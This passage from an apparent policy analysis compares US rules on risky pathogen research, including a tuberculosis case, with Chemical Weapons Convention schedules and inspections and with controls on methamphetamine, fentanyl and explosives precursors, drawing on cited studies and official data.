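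The board addresses part of the complaint about the 2017 framework, because agencies will no longer review risky projects separately. It can also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not covered. But the agencies set up the board and still make the final funding decisions. Britschgi notes that fully independent oversight would require an act of Congress.

The penalties give scientists and universities a strong reason to be cautious. Those who fail to report dangerous results, or deliberately make a false statement, can lose their current funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. Grant terms will also make compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Since scientists risk their careers by declaring too little but only a delay of some months by declaring too much, many will probably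 declare doubtful projects or avoid them, whatever the board would have decided.

The policy's treatment of medical research is less clear than the exemptions of 2014 and 2017. It does not prohibit "development of essential medical products and medical countermeasures", but a footnote explains that reviewers should weigh the medical benefit against the possible harm. A vaccine developer therefore has an argument to make to reviewers and not an exemption to rely on. There is a clearer exemption for purely computational research, including the design of new microbes, unless it involves a foreign institution or person of concern. (AI companies separately block some biology questions.)

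The policy's limits on foreign research go well beyond gain of function. It forbids federal funding for any life sciences research in a country of concern, and "life sciences" covers every branch of biology. A diabetes study in such a country would lose its federal funding even if nobody in the laboratory handled an infectious microbe. Preventing a pandemic does not require a ban this broad, though it may serve other aims, such as keeping American research from rival countries.

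Lipsitch, who supports stricter controls, said officials could implement the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

### A tuberculosis project under each rule

Suppose a laboratory grows TB bacteria in a low dose of a new antibiotic, collects the survivors and reads their genes to learn how they became resistant. Doctors could use the results to test patients for the same mutations, and chemists could look for drugs that still work. The same selection happens in patients whenever treatment fails to kill all the bacteria. Gryphon's researchers used imaginary projects in a similar way when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) was drafting its advice. *Case Studies to Inform Discussions about Defining and Evaluating GoF Studies*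 (Meyer, Ritterson and colleagues, 2016) uses them to show which kinds of work a definition would cover.

| Rule | Microbes covered | Main test | Status of the TB project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 dual-use policies | 15 named agents | One of seven results, including drug resistance | Not covered |
| 2014 pause | Influenza, MERS and SARS viruses | "enhanced pathogenicity and/or transmissibility" in mammals | Not covered |
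| 2017 framework | Any pathogen | "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent" | Almost certainly not covered |
| 2024 policy | A long list, plus any potential pandemic pathogen | "dual use research of concern" or "enhanced pandemic potential" | Probably not covered; at most a review |
| May 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin | One of seven outcomes and "significant societal consequences" | Likely suspension |
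| July 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent | One of seven outcomes and "significant negative societal consequences" | Unrestricted, reviewed or banned, depending on officials' judgement |

The 2017 framework covered pathogens that scientists had made more transmissible or virulent. Drug resistance alone does not make TB bacteria either of these, so the framework did not cover it, even though TB spreads through the air and kills more than a million people a year. Whether the 2024 policy applied is less certain. That policy listed most but not all of Risk Group 3, and TB bacteria, which belong to that group, were probably among the exceptions.

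The May 2025 order changed the project's status even though the experiment was the same. Treatment Action Group found that NIH had listed 12 of the suspended TB awards under the clause on resistance to treatment. NIH could have reached a different result by giving more weight to the order's opening words about pathogenicity and transmissibility. Staff who removed projects from the list may have read the order that way.

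Under the 2026 policy, the category for potential cases may not help much. The laboratory is trying to produce resistant bacteria, so the experiment clearly "seeks" one of the seven outcomes. Whether the government bans it depends on what might happen if the bacteria escaped. One official might imagine an outbreak that the new drug could not treat, while another might note that resistant TB is already common in hospitals and that older drugs would still work against this strain. The laboratory could improve its chances of avoiding a ban by using a weakened strain, but the results might then apply less well to the bacteria that infect patients.

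### Effects on other research

The best long-run evidence about rules on dangerous microbes comes from the select agent programme, which is separate from these funding policies. Anyone who keeps a listed pathogen must register with the government, accept inspections and let the FBI check each person with access, regardless of who funds the research. The 2026 policy leaves these rules unchanged.

Elizabeth Casman and her colleagues found that anthrax and Ebola research produced fewer papers per dollar after the laws of 2001 and 2002. They also found that more scientists and institutions worked on both microbes than before, and that research did not become concentrated in a few large centres. But individual authors entered and left the work faster than in the comparison field. American and foreign scientists also wrote fewer joint papers on anthrax in projects that did not involve live, virulent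 bacteria. Those projects were much less dangerous, so the decline seems to be spillover from the laws, although it could have had other causes.

No comparable study of the 2025 suspensions exists yet, and most of the evidence comes from organisations whose members lost money. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, saying that the agency had stopped TB experiments that laboratories had conducted safely for more than 40 years. It warned that uncertainty could drive scientists out of the field. Treatment Action Group pointed out that some of the suspended studies were trying to weaken the bacteria. These groups have an interest in looser rules, but their complaint about low-risk bacteria is more credible because opponents of gain-of-function research made it too.

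The society also objected to the 2026 policy. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, as saying that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help treat illness. Better facilities would reduce the risk of accidents in every kind of research, but not the risk that someone misuses a published method, which was one of the original objections to the ferret experiments.

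### The suspended projects since July 2026

The new policy did not restart the suspended work. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued the same day as the policy, said that flagged projects would remain paused until agencies had published guidance and set up the review board. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed them as paused in early September, more than a year after the suspensions began.

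The policy gave agencies 90 days to establish the board and 120 days to issue guidance to universities. It is dated 20 July but came out on 28 July, so the deadlines fell in the second halves of October and November. Another passage gives agencies 180 days, until January 2027, to publish guidance for their own programmes. By early December there appeared to be no published NIH guidance and no announcement that the suspended projects had resumed.

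Meanwhile, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, proposes extending its laboratory safety guidelines from genetically altered material to all biological hazards and reducing paperwork for low-risk research. The proposal does not determine which gain-of-function projects can receive funding. When the pause ends, the suspended TB projects will still have to go through the new process, and any that officials place under the ban will permanently lose their federal funding.

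## Controls on chemical weapons precursors

Weapon-makers and ordinary factories use many of the same chemicals, so a ban on everything that could go into a weapon would close much of the chemical industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by having one rule for what is banned and another for which factories must report to inspectors. The treaty took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections.

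### A ban that depends on purpose

The ban covers every toxic chemical and every *precursor* (an ingredient for making one) unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, or law enforcement. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", according to the OPCW's published definition.

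The condition on quantities makes purpose easier to judge. A laboratory can plausibly keep a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but not several tonnes.

The treaty can allow or forbid the same chemical depending on how it is used. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. In 2024 Ukraine asked for help with an incident near the front line, and two laboratories found the tear gas CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench.

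The ban names no chemicals, so it also covers poisons not yet invented. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, since much of the world uses it to treat water. But OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force dropped it on towns, and that use made it a chemical weapon.

### Three schedules and a rule for large plants

The treaty's three lists, or schedules, identify the chemicals that companies have to report, but do not define chemical weapons. The criteria for each schedule are based on civilian use as well as danger. Schedule 1 covers weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, and their close chemical relatives, that have "little or no use" for peaceful purposes. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk but are not produced commercially on a large scale. Schedule 3 chemicals may be produced on that scale, even if armies have used them as weapons.

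The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out most of the thresholds, which apply to a year's activity.

| Category | A site must declare above | Inspectors may visit above | Sales to non-member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g | 100 g | Forbidden |
| Schedule 2, toxic chemicals | 100 kg (1 kg for the incapacitating agent BZ) | 1 tonne (10 kg for BZ) | Forbidden |
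| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Forbidden |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Allowed with a certificate of use |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | No special rule |

Schedule 1 also has a ceiling of one tonne for each country, and companies may make these chemicals only for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals.

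Mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical generally need no declaration. The treaty left the cut-off to later guidelines, and member states agreed on 30% for Schedule 3 chemicals and Schedule 2 precursors. Some schedule entries cover families of chemicals but exempt named chemicals within them, such as the insecticide fonofos.

The last row of the table covers factories that make no listed chemical. Their equipment might be able to produce one, but a rule based only on the lists would miss them. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, this category excludes sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons, which exempts many oil refineries.

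### Thiodiglycol, triethanolamine and phosgene

The controls cover some chemicals with large civilian markets. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, triethanolamine in cosmetics, and phosgene to make plastics. The first two are weapons precursors, and phosgene is itself a poison gas that armies used in the First World War.

| Situation | Thiodiglycol (Schedule 2) | Triethanolamine (Schedule 3) | Phosgene (Schedule 3) |
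|---|---|---|---|
| A plant makes 20 tonnes a year | Declares; open to inspection | No declaration | No declaration |
| A plant makes 100 tonnes a year | Declares; open to inspection | Declares | Declares |
| A plant makes 500 tonnes a year | Declares; open to inspection | Declares; open to inspection | Declares; open to inspection |
| A factory buys and uses 20 tonnes a year | Declares; open to inspection | No declaration | No declaration |

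The fourth row differs because Schedule 2 covers companies that process or consume a chemical, while Schedule 3 covers only those that produce it. An ink manufacturer that buys 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol therefore has to declare it, but a printer who buys ink containing 10% thiodiglycol does not. A cosmetics company can use any amount of triethanolamine without declaring its factory under the treaty.

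Phosgene has lighter rules than an ingredient of ink, even though it needs no further processing to be a weapon, because so many plastics factories depend on it that strict controls would do far more damage to industry. The treaty still bans anyone from keeping it as a weapon.

### Export licences and the Australia Group

The treaty leaves most trade between its members unrestricted. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments, adds export licensing. It was formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Its members agree on common lists, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. The group's *Export Control List* (2025) includes chemicals that the treaty does not schedule, such as potassium fluoride, which manufacturers use to etch glass. An older version listed 64 precursors, about 25 of which were not in the treaty's schedules.

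An exporter has to check its products against the list, apply for a licence for any that are on it, and tell officials who the buyer is and what the chemical is for. Officials consider whether that use makes sense, whether the buyer is genuine, and what record the buyer's country has. Unlisted chemicals also need a licence if they are destined for a weapons programme. Members tell one another about refusals so that a buyer can't try one country after another. The WTO lists penalties for breaking the controls among the requirements for joining.

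The Australia Group describes licensing as a way for legitimate trade to "proceed unfettered". Most members refuse very few applications, but, as with the American encryption rules, a low refusal rate is poor evidence that the burden on trade is small. It may also mean that officials accept plausible stories. In January 2012, during Syria's civil war, Britain licensed the sale of potassium fluoride and sodium fluoride to a Syrian company that said it needed them to finish aluminium shower and window frames. The government revoked the licences that summer, before anything had been shipped.

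Iran and some other countries outside the group object to the licensing itself. The treaty bars its parties from maintaining trade restrictions among themselves that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", and critics argue that the group's licensing is such a restriction. The group's members reply that the treaty also forbids them to help anyone acquire chemical weapons, and that they can hardly comply without knowing who is buying.

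### What industry inspections involve

At the end of 2024 there were 5,502 declarable facilities in 80 countries, according to the OPCW (2025). About 84% were in the category for unlisted organic chemicals. This category makes more sense as a check on factories that could switch to making weapons than as a way to monitor known weapons ingredients, for which it is far too broad. The burden on each factory is small because inspections are rare.

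| Type of facility | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

The treaty also limits the length and number of inspections. Inspectors can spend up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site and 24 hours at a plant making unlisted chemicals, unless the host country agrees to more. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals combined, a country receives at most three inspections a year plus 5% of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 1,000 such sites would reach that maximum, and each site would be inspected once every 50 years on average.

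Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in their 200 industrial inspections in 2024, though 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention and 108 led to requests for more information in declarations. This is weak evidence that nobody is cheating, because plants making unlisted chemicals get five days' notice, inspectors took samples on only six visits, and a company that was cheating could use an undeclared site.

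### The cost to companies

The best available figure for the cost of compliance is an American estimate of paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) puts the burden at 15,815 hours a year for 725 respondents, or about 22 hours each. It lists the cost to the public as zero, which leaves out staff pay. At $30 an hour, the rate the bureau used for its intrusion software rule, the total would be about $474,000. Even at $100 an hour, it would be about $1.6 million, for an industry with annual sales of hundreds of billions of dollars. The estimate excludes lost sales and interrupted production, and it comes from the agency that imposes the requirement.

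Britain collects more information than the treaty's site thresholds require. It sets no minimum quantity for reporting Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so that it can compile national totals. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records 253 organisations that reported amounts below the thresholds, compared with 76 declarations above them. Most of the organisations that report therefore handle quantities too small to concern inspectors. Inspectors visited only three British sites making unlisted organic chemicals in 2025.

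The same report allows a rough test of whether the treaty drove companies away from listed chemicals. Between 1998 and 2025, the number of British organisations declaring unlisted organic chemicals fell from 153 to 66, and the number declaring Schedule 3 chemicals fell from 14 to none. The number declaring Schedule 2 chemicals was nine in both years, though it rose to 19 in between. If the treaty had caused the decline, the number declaring Schedule 2 chemicals should have fallen more than the number declaring unlisted ones, because the rules for Schedule 2 are much stricter. A general contraction of British chemical manufacturing is a more likely explanation. But the numbers are small, and they count organisations rather than the quantity of chemicals.

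The US government asks companies every year whether the treaty's restrictions harm them, but only the restrictions on Schedule 1 chemicals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Impact of the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) traces the inquiry to a condition that the Senate attached when it approved the treaty in 1997. The government must certify annually that the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals are not "significantly" harming legitimate chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms. Schedule 1 has the tightest restrictions, so it is a sensible place to look for serious harm, but it accounts for only 28 of the world's 5,502 declarable facilities. The inquiry doesn't cover chemicals outside Schedule 1, such as the thiodiglycol used in making ink.

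Treaty members have changed at least one rule that harmed legitimate work. The original treaty required 30 days' notice before a Schedule 1 chemical crossed a border. This hindered laboratories that need tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, to test seafood. In 1999 members dropped the waiting period for medical and diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin.

There appears to be no published estimate of how much trade the treaty or the Australia Group has prevented. The treaty's ban on selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members can't affect many customers, because only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it. Nobody seems to have measured how many manufacturers avoid a listed ingredient to escape the paperwork, or how many sales are delayed by the Australia Group's licensing.

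### Why the costs may be low

The main reason is probably that most of these rules require companies to report what they do rather than ask permission. The strictest limits apply to chemicals that hardly any company wants. Listing a chemical in Schedule 3 by mistake creates some paperwork for its manufacturer, whereas a mistaken listing under the American gain-of-function policy can end a research project.

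Chemical companies also helped design the system. Trade associations advised the negotiators, and some firms hosted trial inspections before the treaty was finished. Companies and national authorities still meet every year, and the OPCW (2025) planned the twelfth of these meetings for October 2025. Industry's involvement helped keep the rules workable, but it may also have contributed to the short visits and low limits on inspections.

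Another advantage is that chemicals are physical goods, so officials can compare what one country says it exported with what another says it imported. But of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold in 2023, 567 (70%) showed discrepancies. Most of these probably have innocent causes, such as a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January, but with so many mismatches, a real diversion would be hard to spot.

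### Syria and the missing nerve agents

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and declared a stockpile for destruction. Inspectors soon found gaps in its declaration. Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development sites and activities involving six more chemical agents. By the end of 2024, the OPCW had resolved only seven of the 26 issues it had raised. Inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a government research centre in November 2018, and six years later Syria still hadn't given them enough information to resolve the issue.

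President Assad fled in December 2024, and the new government has cooperated. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared. This was the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The OPCW (2026) calls Syria its most complex and resource-intensive case.

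Syria is evidence that the treaty can fail badly, but not that its industrial rules are too narrow. The government hid a military programme, which more reporting by ink and cosmetics manufacturers would not have revealed. Members can request a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site in another country, even an undeclared one, but none did in 2024. Elsewhere the treaty has achieved a great deal. Eight countries declared stockpiles of chemical weapons, and by July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of everything declared, including more than 70,000 tonnes of the most dangerous category.

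The Novichok nerve agents were not on any schedule when someone used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, although Soviet scientists had developed them decades earlier. The attack was still illegal, because the ban depends on a chemical's intended use. But the omission mattered for inspections, since companies didn't have to declare these agents as Schedule 1 chemicals and inspectors take samples to look for scheduled chemicals.

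In November 2019, members agreed to add four entries to Schedule 1, the first additions since the treaty took effect. While members were considering changes, the US Commerce Department asked companies whether adding five families of chemicals would harm them, FreightWaves reported. The lists could have changed sooner, because a technical amendment takes effect without a vote if the OPCW's executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. But listing an agent also publicises it, which gave governments a reason to hesitate.

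A threshold of one tonne is low enough to reveal ingredients for a national arsenal, but a small group can do serious harm with much less. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Islamic State fired mustard gas at the Syrian town of Marea in September 2015, and a field hospital treated 55 casualties. Governments deal with small purchases separately, for example by limiting the medicines and household chemicals that shops can sell.

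## Controls on drug and explosives precursors sold to the public

Pseudoephedrine is a common decongestant that illegal producers can turn into methamphetamine, an addictive stimulant. Almost everyone who buys it has a cold or an allergy, but the few who want to make methamphetamine buy the same tablets. A few customers can buy enough from a pharmacy to supply a home laboratory, so the controls have to apply to very small sales.

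### Purchase limits and logbooks

For almost twenty years Congress tried to control methamphetamine precursors without restricting ordinary shoppers. After each new law, producers switched to a source that was still unregulated, according to *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013).

| Year of law | What it newly regulated | What stayed easy to buy |
|---|---|---|
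| 1988 | Bulk powder | Tablets and other finished forms |
| 1993 | Non-prescription ephedrine, a closely related medicine | Pseudoephedrine products |
| 1996 | Sales above 24 grams | Blister packs of any quantity |
| 2000 | Sales above 9 grams | Blister packs of any quantity |

The exemption for blister packs spared people with colds, but it also supplied small laboratories. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states passed laws restricting the medicines themselves. The federal *Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005*, which President Bush signed in March 2006, then set minimum rules for the whole country:

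- A customer may buy up to 3.6 grams a day, and up to 9 grams in 30 days from a shop or 7.5 grams by mail.
- The customer must show photo identification and sign a logbook, which the shop keeps for at least two years.
- The shop must keep the products behind the counter or in a locked cabinet.

Buying a single packet of up to 60 milligrams, one adult dose, requires no logbook entry. The limits apply to every form of the medicine, including children's products and liquids, according to *New Combat Meth Law Limits Consumer Purchases* (2006) by the supermarket trade group FMI.

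An adult taking the maximum labelled dose of 240 milligrams every day would use 7.2 grams in 30 days. The monthly limit is therefore enough for any one patient, though a parent buying for several teenagers with hay fever could reach it.

The law uses the amount a person buys as a rough guide to what they intend to do with it. Producers can get round this by sending many people to buy a legal amount each, a practice called "smurfing". When shops kept separate paper logbooks, even one person could exceed the limit undetected by visiting several shops. GAO, the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress, found that police discoveries of laboratories and their waste fell through 2007 but rose again once producers changed how they bought pseudoephedrine and made the drug. Most states now use a shared electronic log, which can stop one person from buying too much but not a group whose members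 each stay under the limit.

### The supply shutdown of 1995

An operation that hardly affected pharmacy customers caused a much larger disruption of the methamphetamine market. In mid-1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that may have provided more than half of the precursors used by illegal producers nationwide. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) compared monthly records, mostly from California, before and after the shutdown.

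The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50% and treatment admissions by 35%. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, but there was no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The study had no comparison group of states unaffected by the shutdown, so it relies mainly on timing. Relying on timing is usually a weakness, but few other events could have changed price, purity and admissions so sharply within months.

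The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to theirs within eighteen. Dobkin and Nicosia thought that the operation succeeded because few companies supplied the precursors, and that it would be hard to repeat with cocaine or heroin. For patients, the restriction was about as narrow as possible, because it removed suppliers to illegal laboratories but left the medicine on store shelves.

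### Fewer laboratories but no less methamphetamine

The retail laws are easier to evaluate because states adopted them at different times. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg used difference-in-differences, comparing states that had just introduced restrictions with states that had not yet. They controlled for fixed differences between states, nationwide changes in each month, and each state's existing trend. In the year before a typical state acted, its laboratory numbers were not already falling relative to other states.

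They estimate that the laws reduced the number of laboratories police discovered by 36%, or about five a month in a state where police had been finding fourteen.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the retail laws |
|---|---|
| Laboratories making under 2 ounces at a time | Down 32% |
| Laboratories making 2 to 8 ounces | Down 54% |
| Larger laboratories | Down 22%, but not statistically distinguishable from zero |
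| Production capacity within the state | Down about 26% |
| Price of methamphetamine | No clear change |
| Purity | No fall; possibly a small rise |
| Positive drug tests at work and in hospital | No clear change |
| Arrests for sale or possession | No clear change |

Police find only some laboratories, so a change in the number found could reflect a change in policing. Some police forces used the logbooks to visit frequent buyers, which would have made discovery more likely and led the study to understate the real fall in laboratories. The study would have overstated the national fall if producers had moved to states without a law.

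Several large chains, including Walmart, CVS and Target, planned to apply the restrictions nationwide from about August 2005, even where no law required them to. This could have skewed the study's results, because customers in the comparison states would have faced the same limits. Dobkin and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the 22 states that had acted before that date, and got similar results.

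The finding on drug use is fairly strong for workers, because the estimate for workplace tests was close to zero and its margin of error ruled out a fall of 10% or more. But those data ended in April 2006, so they covered the last states only briefly, and the hospital estimates were less precise.

The most likely explanation is that methamphetamine from elsewhere replaced what the small laboratories had made. The DEA estimated that laboratories producing less than ten pounds at a time supplied only 35% of American consumption in 2004. Seizures at the Mexican border rose by 19% between 2004 and 2006.

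This also helps explain why officials were more optimistic at first. A DEA spokesman said in Capital News Service's *Have a Cold?* (2007) that the law was working and that early signs suggested a drop in laboratories and use. Positive hospital tests did fall after 2005, but they fell in all states at the same time, including those that had adopted restrictions much earlier, so the laws probably weren't the cause.

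Closing small laboratories still had some benefit, because they cause fires and leave toxic waste in houses where other people live. It may also have reduced crime. In a preliminary paper, the economist D'Este found that crime fell by 8 to 16% after the retail limits, which is hard to reconcile with unchanged drug use unless the local laboratories themselves had attracted crime or heavier users.

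*The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* examined the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the market. It found that organised crime became more involved after precursors were controlled, and it found no clear improvement in public health.

### Prescriptions in Oregon and Mississippi

Two states, Oregon from 2006 and Mississippi from 2010, went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. This makes smurfing much harder, because every buyer has to persuade a doctor. But a person with a blocked nose may also have to pay for an appointment.

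Oregon's prescription rule probably added little to what the purchase limits and other changes had already achieved. Supporters could cite steep falls in laboratory seizures in both states. But *Changing over-the-counter ephedrine and pseudoephedrine products*, a study of monthly seizures, found that seizures in Oregon and in nearby western states, which had no prescription rule, had mostly reached their lowest point months before Oregon's rule began.

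Mississippi's law seems to have had more effect. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared the state with a weighted average of other states, chosen to resemble it before the law. They found fewer small laboratories but no effect on the price of methamphetamine, and concluded that the law was unlikely to change drug use much because production could move elsewhere.

Both legislatures voted in 2021 to end the requirement, and customers could buy the medicine without a prescription again from January 2022. KOIN, a Portland television station, reported that Oregon's Senate passed the change 27 to 2. Oregon adopted the federal limits of 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month, while Mississippi set its monthly limit at 7.2 grams. Both states also introduced electronic tracking.

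Lawmakers had more than one reason for the change. The Associated Press reported that Mississippi senator Joey Fillingane cited an increase in methamphetamine smuggled from abroad, and that some customers had complained that the decongestants sold without a prescription were too weak. The manufacturers' trade association, CHPA (2021), had long opposed the prescription rules and called Oregon's repeal "a major victory for consumers". The association had an obvious commercial interest, but the evidence on laboratories and drug use supports the repeal reasonably well, at least in Oregon.

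### What the rules cost patients

Dobkin and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet fully measured the burden on shops and consumers, and left that for later work. Each customer loses little time, but the total adds up. If showing identification and signing the log took three minutes, ten million purchases would take 500,000 hours of customers' time, not counting pharmacists' time. If each purchase instead required an hour-long trip to a doctor, the total would be ten million hours.

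A customer without photo identification can't buy more than a single dose of pseudoephedrine at a time, and one who arrives after the pharmacy counter has closed may have to go without. Sales figures don't distinguish these customers from people who no longer have a cold, or from smurfs, who buy small amounts for methamphetamine makers, who have stopped buying. A fall in sales is therefore a poor measure of what patients lost.

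The largest cost to patients may have come from phenylephrine, a substitute that illegal producers can't readily turn into methamphetamine. Manufacturers reformulated many decongestants with it so they could keep selling them on open shelves. By 2022 Americans were spending about $1.8 billion a year on products that contained it.

Phenylephrine taken by mouth appears not to work as a nasal decongestant. In September 2023 a panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted unanimously that the evidence did not support the effectiveness of the standard dose. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Proposal to Remove Oral Phenylephrine from the OTC Monograph* adds that the panel saw no good evidence that a higher dose would be both safe and effective. The FDA then proposed to remove it from the list of ingredients that companies can sell without individual approval, and took comments until May 2025.

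In July 2026 the removal of oral phenylephrine was still a proposal. FDA's *Key Information about Nonprescription, Over-the-Counter (OTC), Oral Phenylephrine* said that companies could continue selling the products, although some pharmacies might choose to remove them. A final order would take effect a year after publication, so the products will stay legal until at least the middle of 2027. CHPA, which had campaigned for easier access to pseudoephedrine, also opposes removing phenylephrine, according to Chain Drug Review's *CHPA pushes back on FDA proposal to reverse oral phenylephrine's OTC status*.

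The purchase limits are only partly to blame for that spending. Many of the products also contain painkillers or other ingredients that do work, and the FDA had accepted phenylephrine as effective long before 2006. No law required companies to use it. But the limits gave them a strong reason to switch, and many customers who bought a familiar brand off the shelf got a decongestant that didn't work.

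### Other precursors and chemical families

Mexico restricted the cold medicine pseudoephedrine in 2008 and 2009, and large methamphetamine producers there turned to other starting materials. DEA's *Annual Methamphetamine Report* for 2024 found that the samples it profiled came mainly from a different precursor and had an average purity of 95.2%, higher than before the 1995 shutdown. American patients must still show identification to buy pseudoephedrine, though it is now a minor source of methamphetamine. The limits may still be useful, since small laboratories might return if anyone could again buy pseudoephedrine by the case.

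Producers of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, can also switch ingredients when the government restricts one. The DEA has therefore listed some precursors together with their close chemical relatives. Its 2023 rule, *Designation of 4-Piperidone as a List I Chemical*, covers 4-piperidone and several such groups. The weapons treaty lists families of chemicals for the same reason.

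Controls on a whole chemical family are harder to evade than controls on a single named chemical, but they can also cover chemicals with lawful uses that regulators don't know about. The DEA (2024) asked companies about the legitimate uses of one fentanyl precursor. By July 2026 it was proposing to list that chemical's whole family, and the DEA (2026) had announced no final rule by 4 December.

The agency still lists individual chemicals. DEA's *Designation of Propionyl Chloride as a List I Chemical* (2026) took effect in April. The chemical has lawful uses in making dyes, medicines and farm products. Anyone who makes, distributes, imports or exports it must now register, keep records and report suspicious orders. These rules apply to any quantity, and to mixtures at any concentration unless a manufacturer obtains an exemption. A factory or laboratory that only uses the chemical doesn't have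 to register.

That exemption helps users only if someone will still sell to them. The agency found 20 American distributors, 17 of them unregistered, and expected those 17 to stop selling the chemical rather than pay $1,850 a year and meet the security rules. It called the cost minimal because the three registered companies probably account for most sales, and some of the others may list the chemical without ever selling any. This is plausible, but the agency also said it could not estimate the cost, and it received no comments on that question. Small buyers may not have known to comment, since a university laboratory that buys one bottle a year is unlikely to read the Federal Register.

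Controls on some precursors carry almost no such risk. In 2026 the DEA also listed a methamphetamine ingredient with no known legitimate use, which should affect only the drug trade.

It will be hard to tell whether the fentanyl rules save lives, because deaths involving synthetic opioids fell from 72,776 in 2023 to a provisional 48,018 in 2024, well before the 2026 rule. A further fall could be a continuation of that trend.

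### Laboratory glassware in Texas

Texas extended its drug controls from ingredients to equipment. Until 2019, it required a permit for "chemical laboratory apparatus", and failing to get one was a crime. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Laws and Regulations* page defines this as equipment "designed, made or adapted" to manufacture a controlled substance. Its examples include condensers, filter funnels, transformers and the Erlenmeyer flask, the cone-shaped flask found in almost every school chemistry room.

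The opening words could be read to cover only flasks that someone made or adapted for producing drugs. But manufacturers don't design Erlenmeyer flasks for that purpose, so the entry would then cover hardly anything. A cautious seller would assume that the entry covered all of them. Read that way, the rule was extremely over-inclusive, because glassware is useful for nearly every kind of chemistry. It was also easy to evade, since a drug producer can use kitchen jars or buy a flask in another state.

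A separate law required state officials to agree on reporting arrangements with schools and universities. This helped institutions but not individuals, such as a teenager with a home laboratory or a retired chemist.

The legislature repealed the permit and the associated offence in September 2019. Texas DPS's *86th Texas Legislature Repeals Requirement for a Permit* (2020) explains that people who use the equipment must still keep records, report losses and thefts, and let officers inspect their records. Under Texas Health and Safety Code's *Section 481.138*, selling or receiving the apparatus without following the record-keeping rules is a state jail felony punishable by up to two years in custody. The state therefore no longer requires permission but still regulates much of what the old rule covered, although people often describe that rule as a ban on owning a flask without a permit and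 tend to assume the repeal ended the regulation.

There appears to be no study of how many drug laboratories the permit requirement prevented or how many people gave up chemistry because of it. If officials rarely enforced the requirement against hobbyists, the practical harm may have been slight, but hobbyists couldn't safely rely on lax enforcement.

### Explosives precursors in the European Union

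The European Union has a similar problem with chemicals that people can use to make bombs at home. The European Commission lists five terrorist attacks with homemade explosives between 2015 and 2019, including the Paris attacks of 2015 and the Manchester bombing of 2017. Some of the ingredients have ordinary uses in cleaning, gardening and hobbies.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148*, which has applied since February 2021, limits the concentration at which shops can sell certain chemicals to the public. People use weak solutions of hydrogen peroxide, for example, to bleach hair and disinfect surfaces, and anyone may buy it at up to 12%. Each member state can choose whether to license individuals to buy it at up to 35%.

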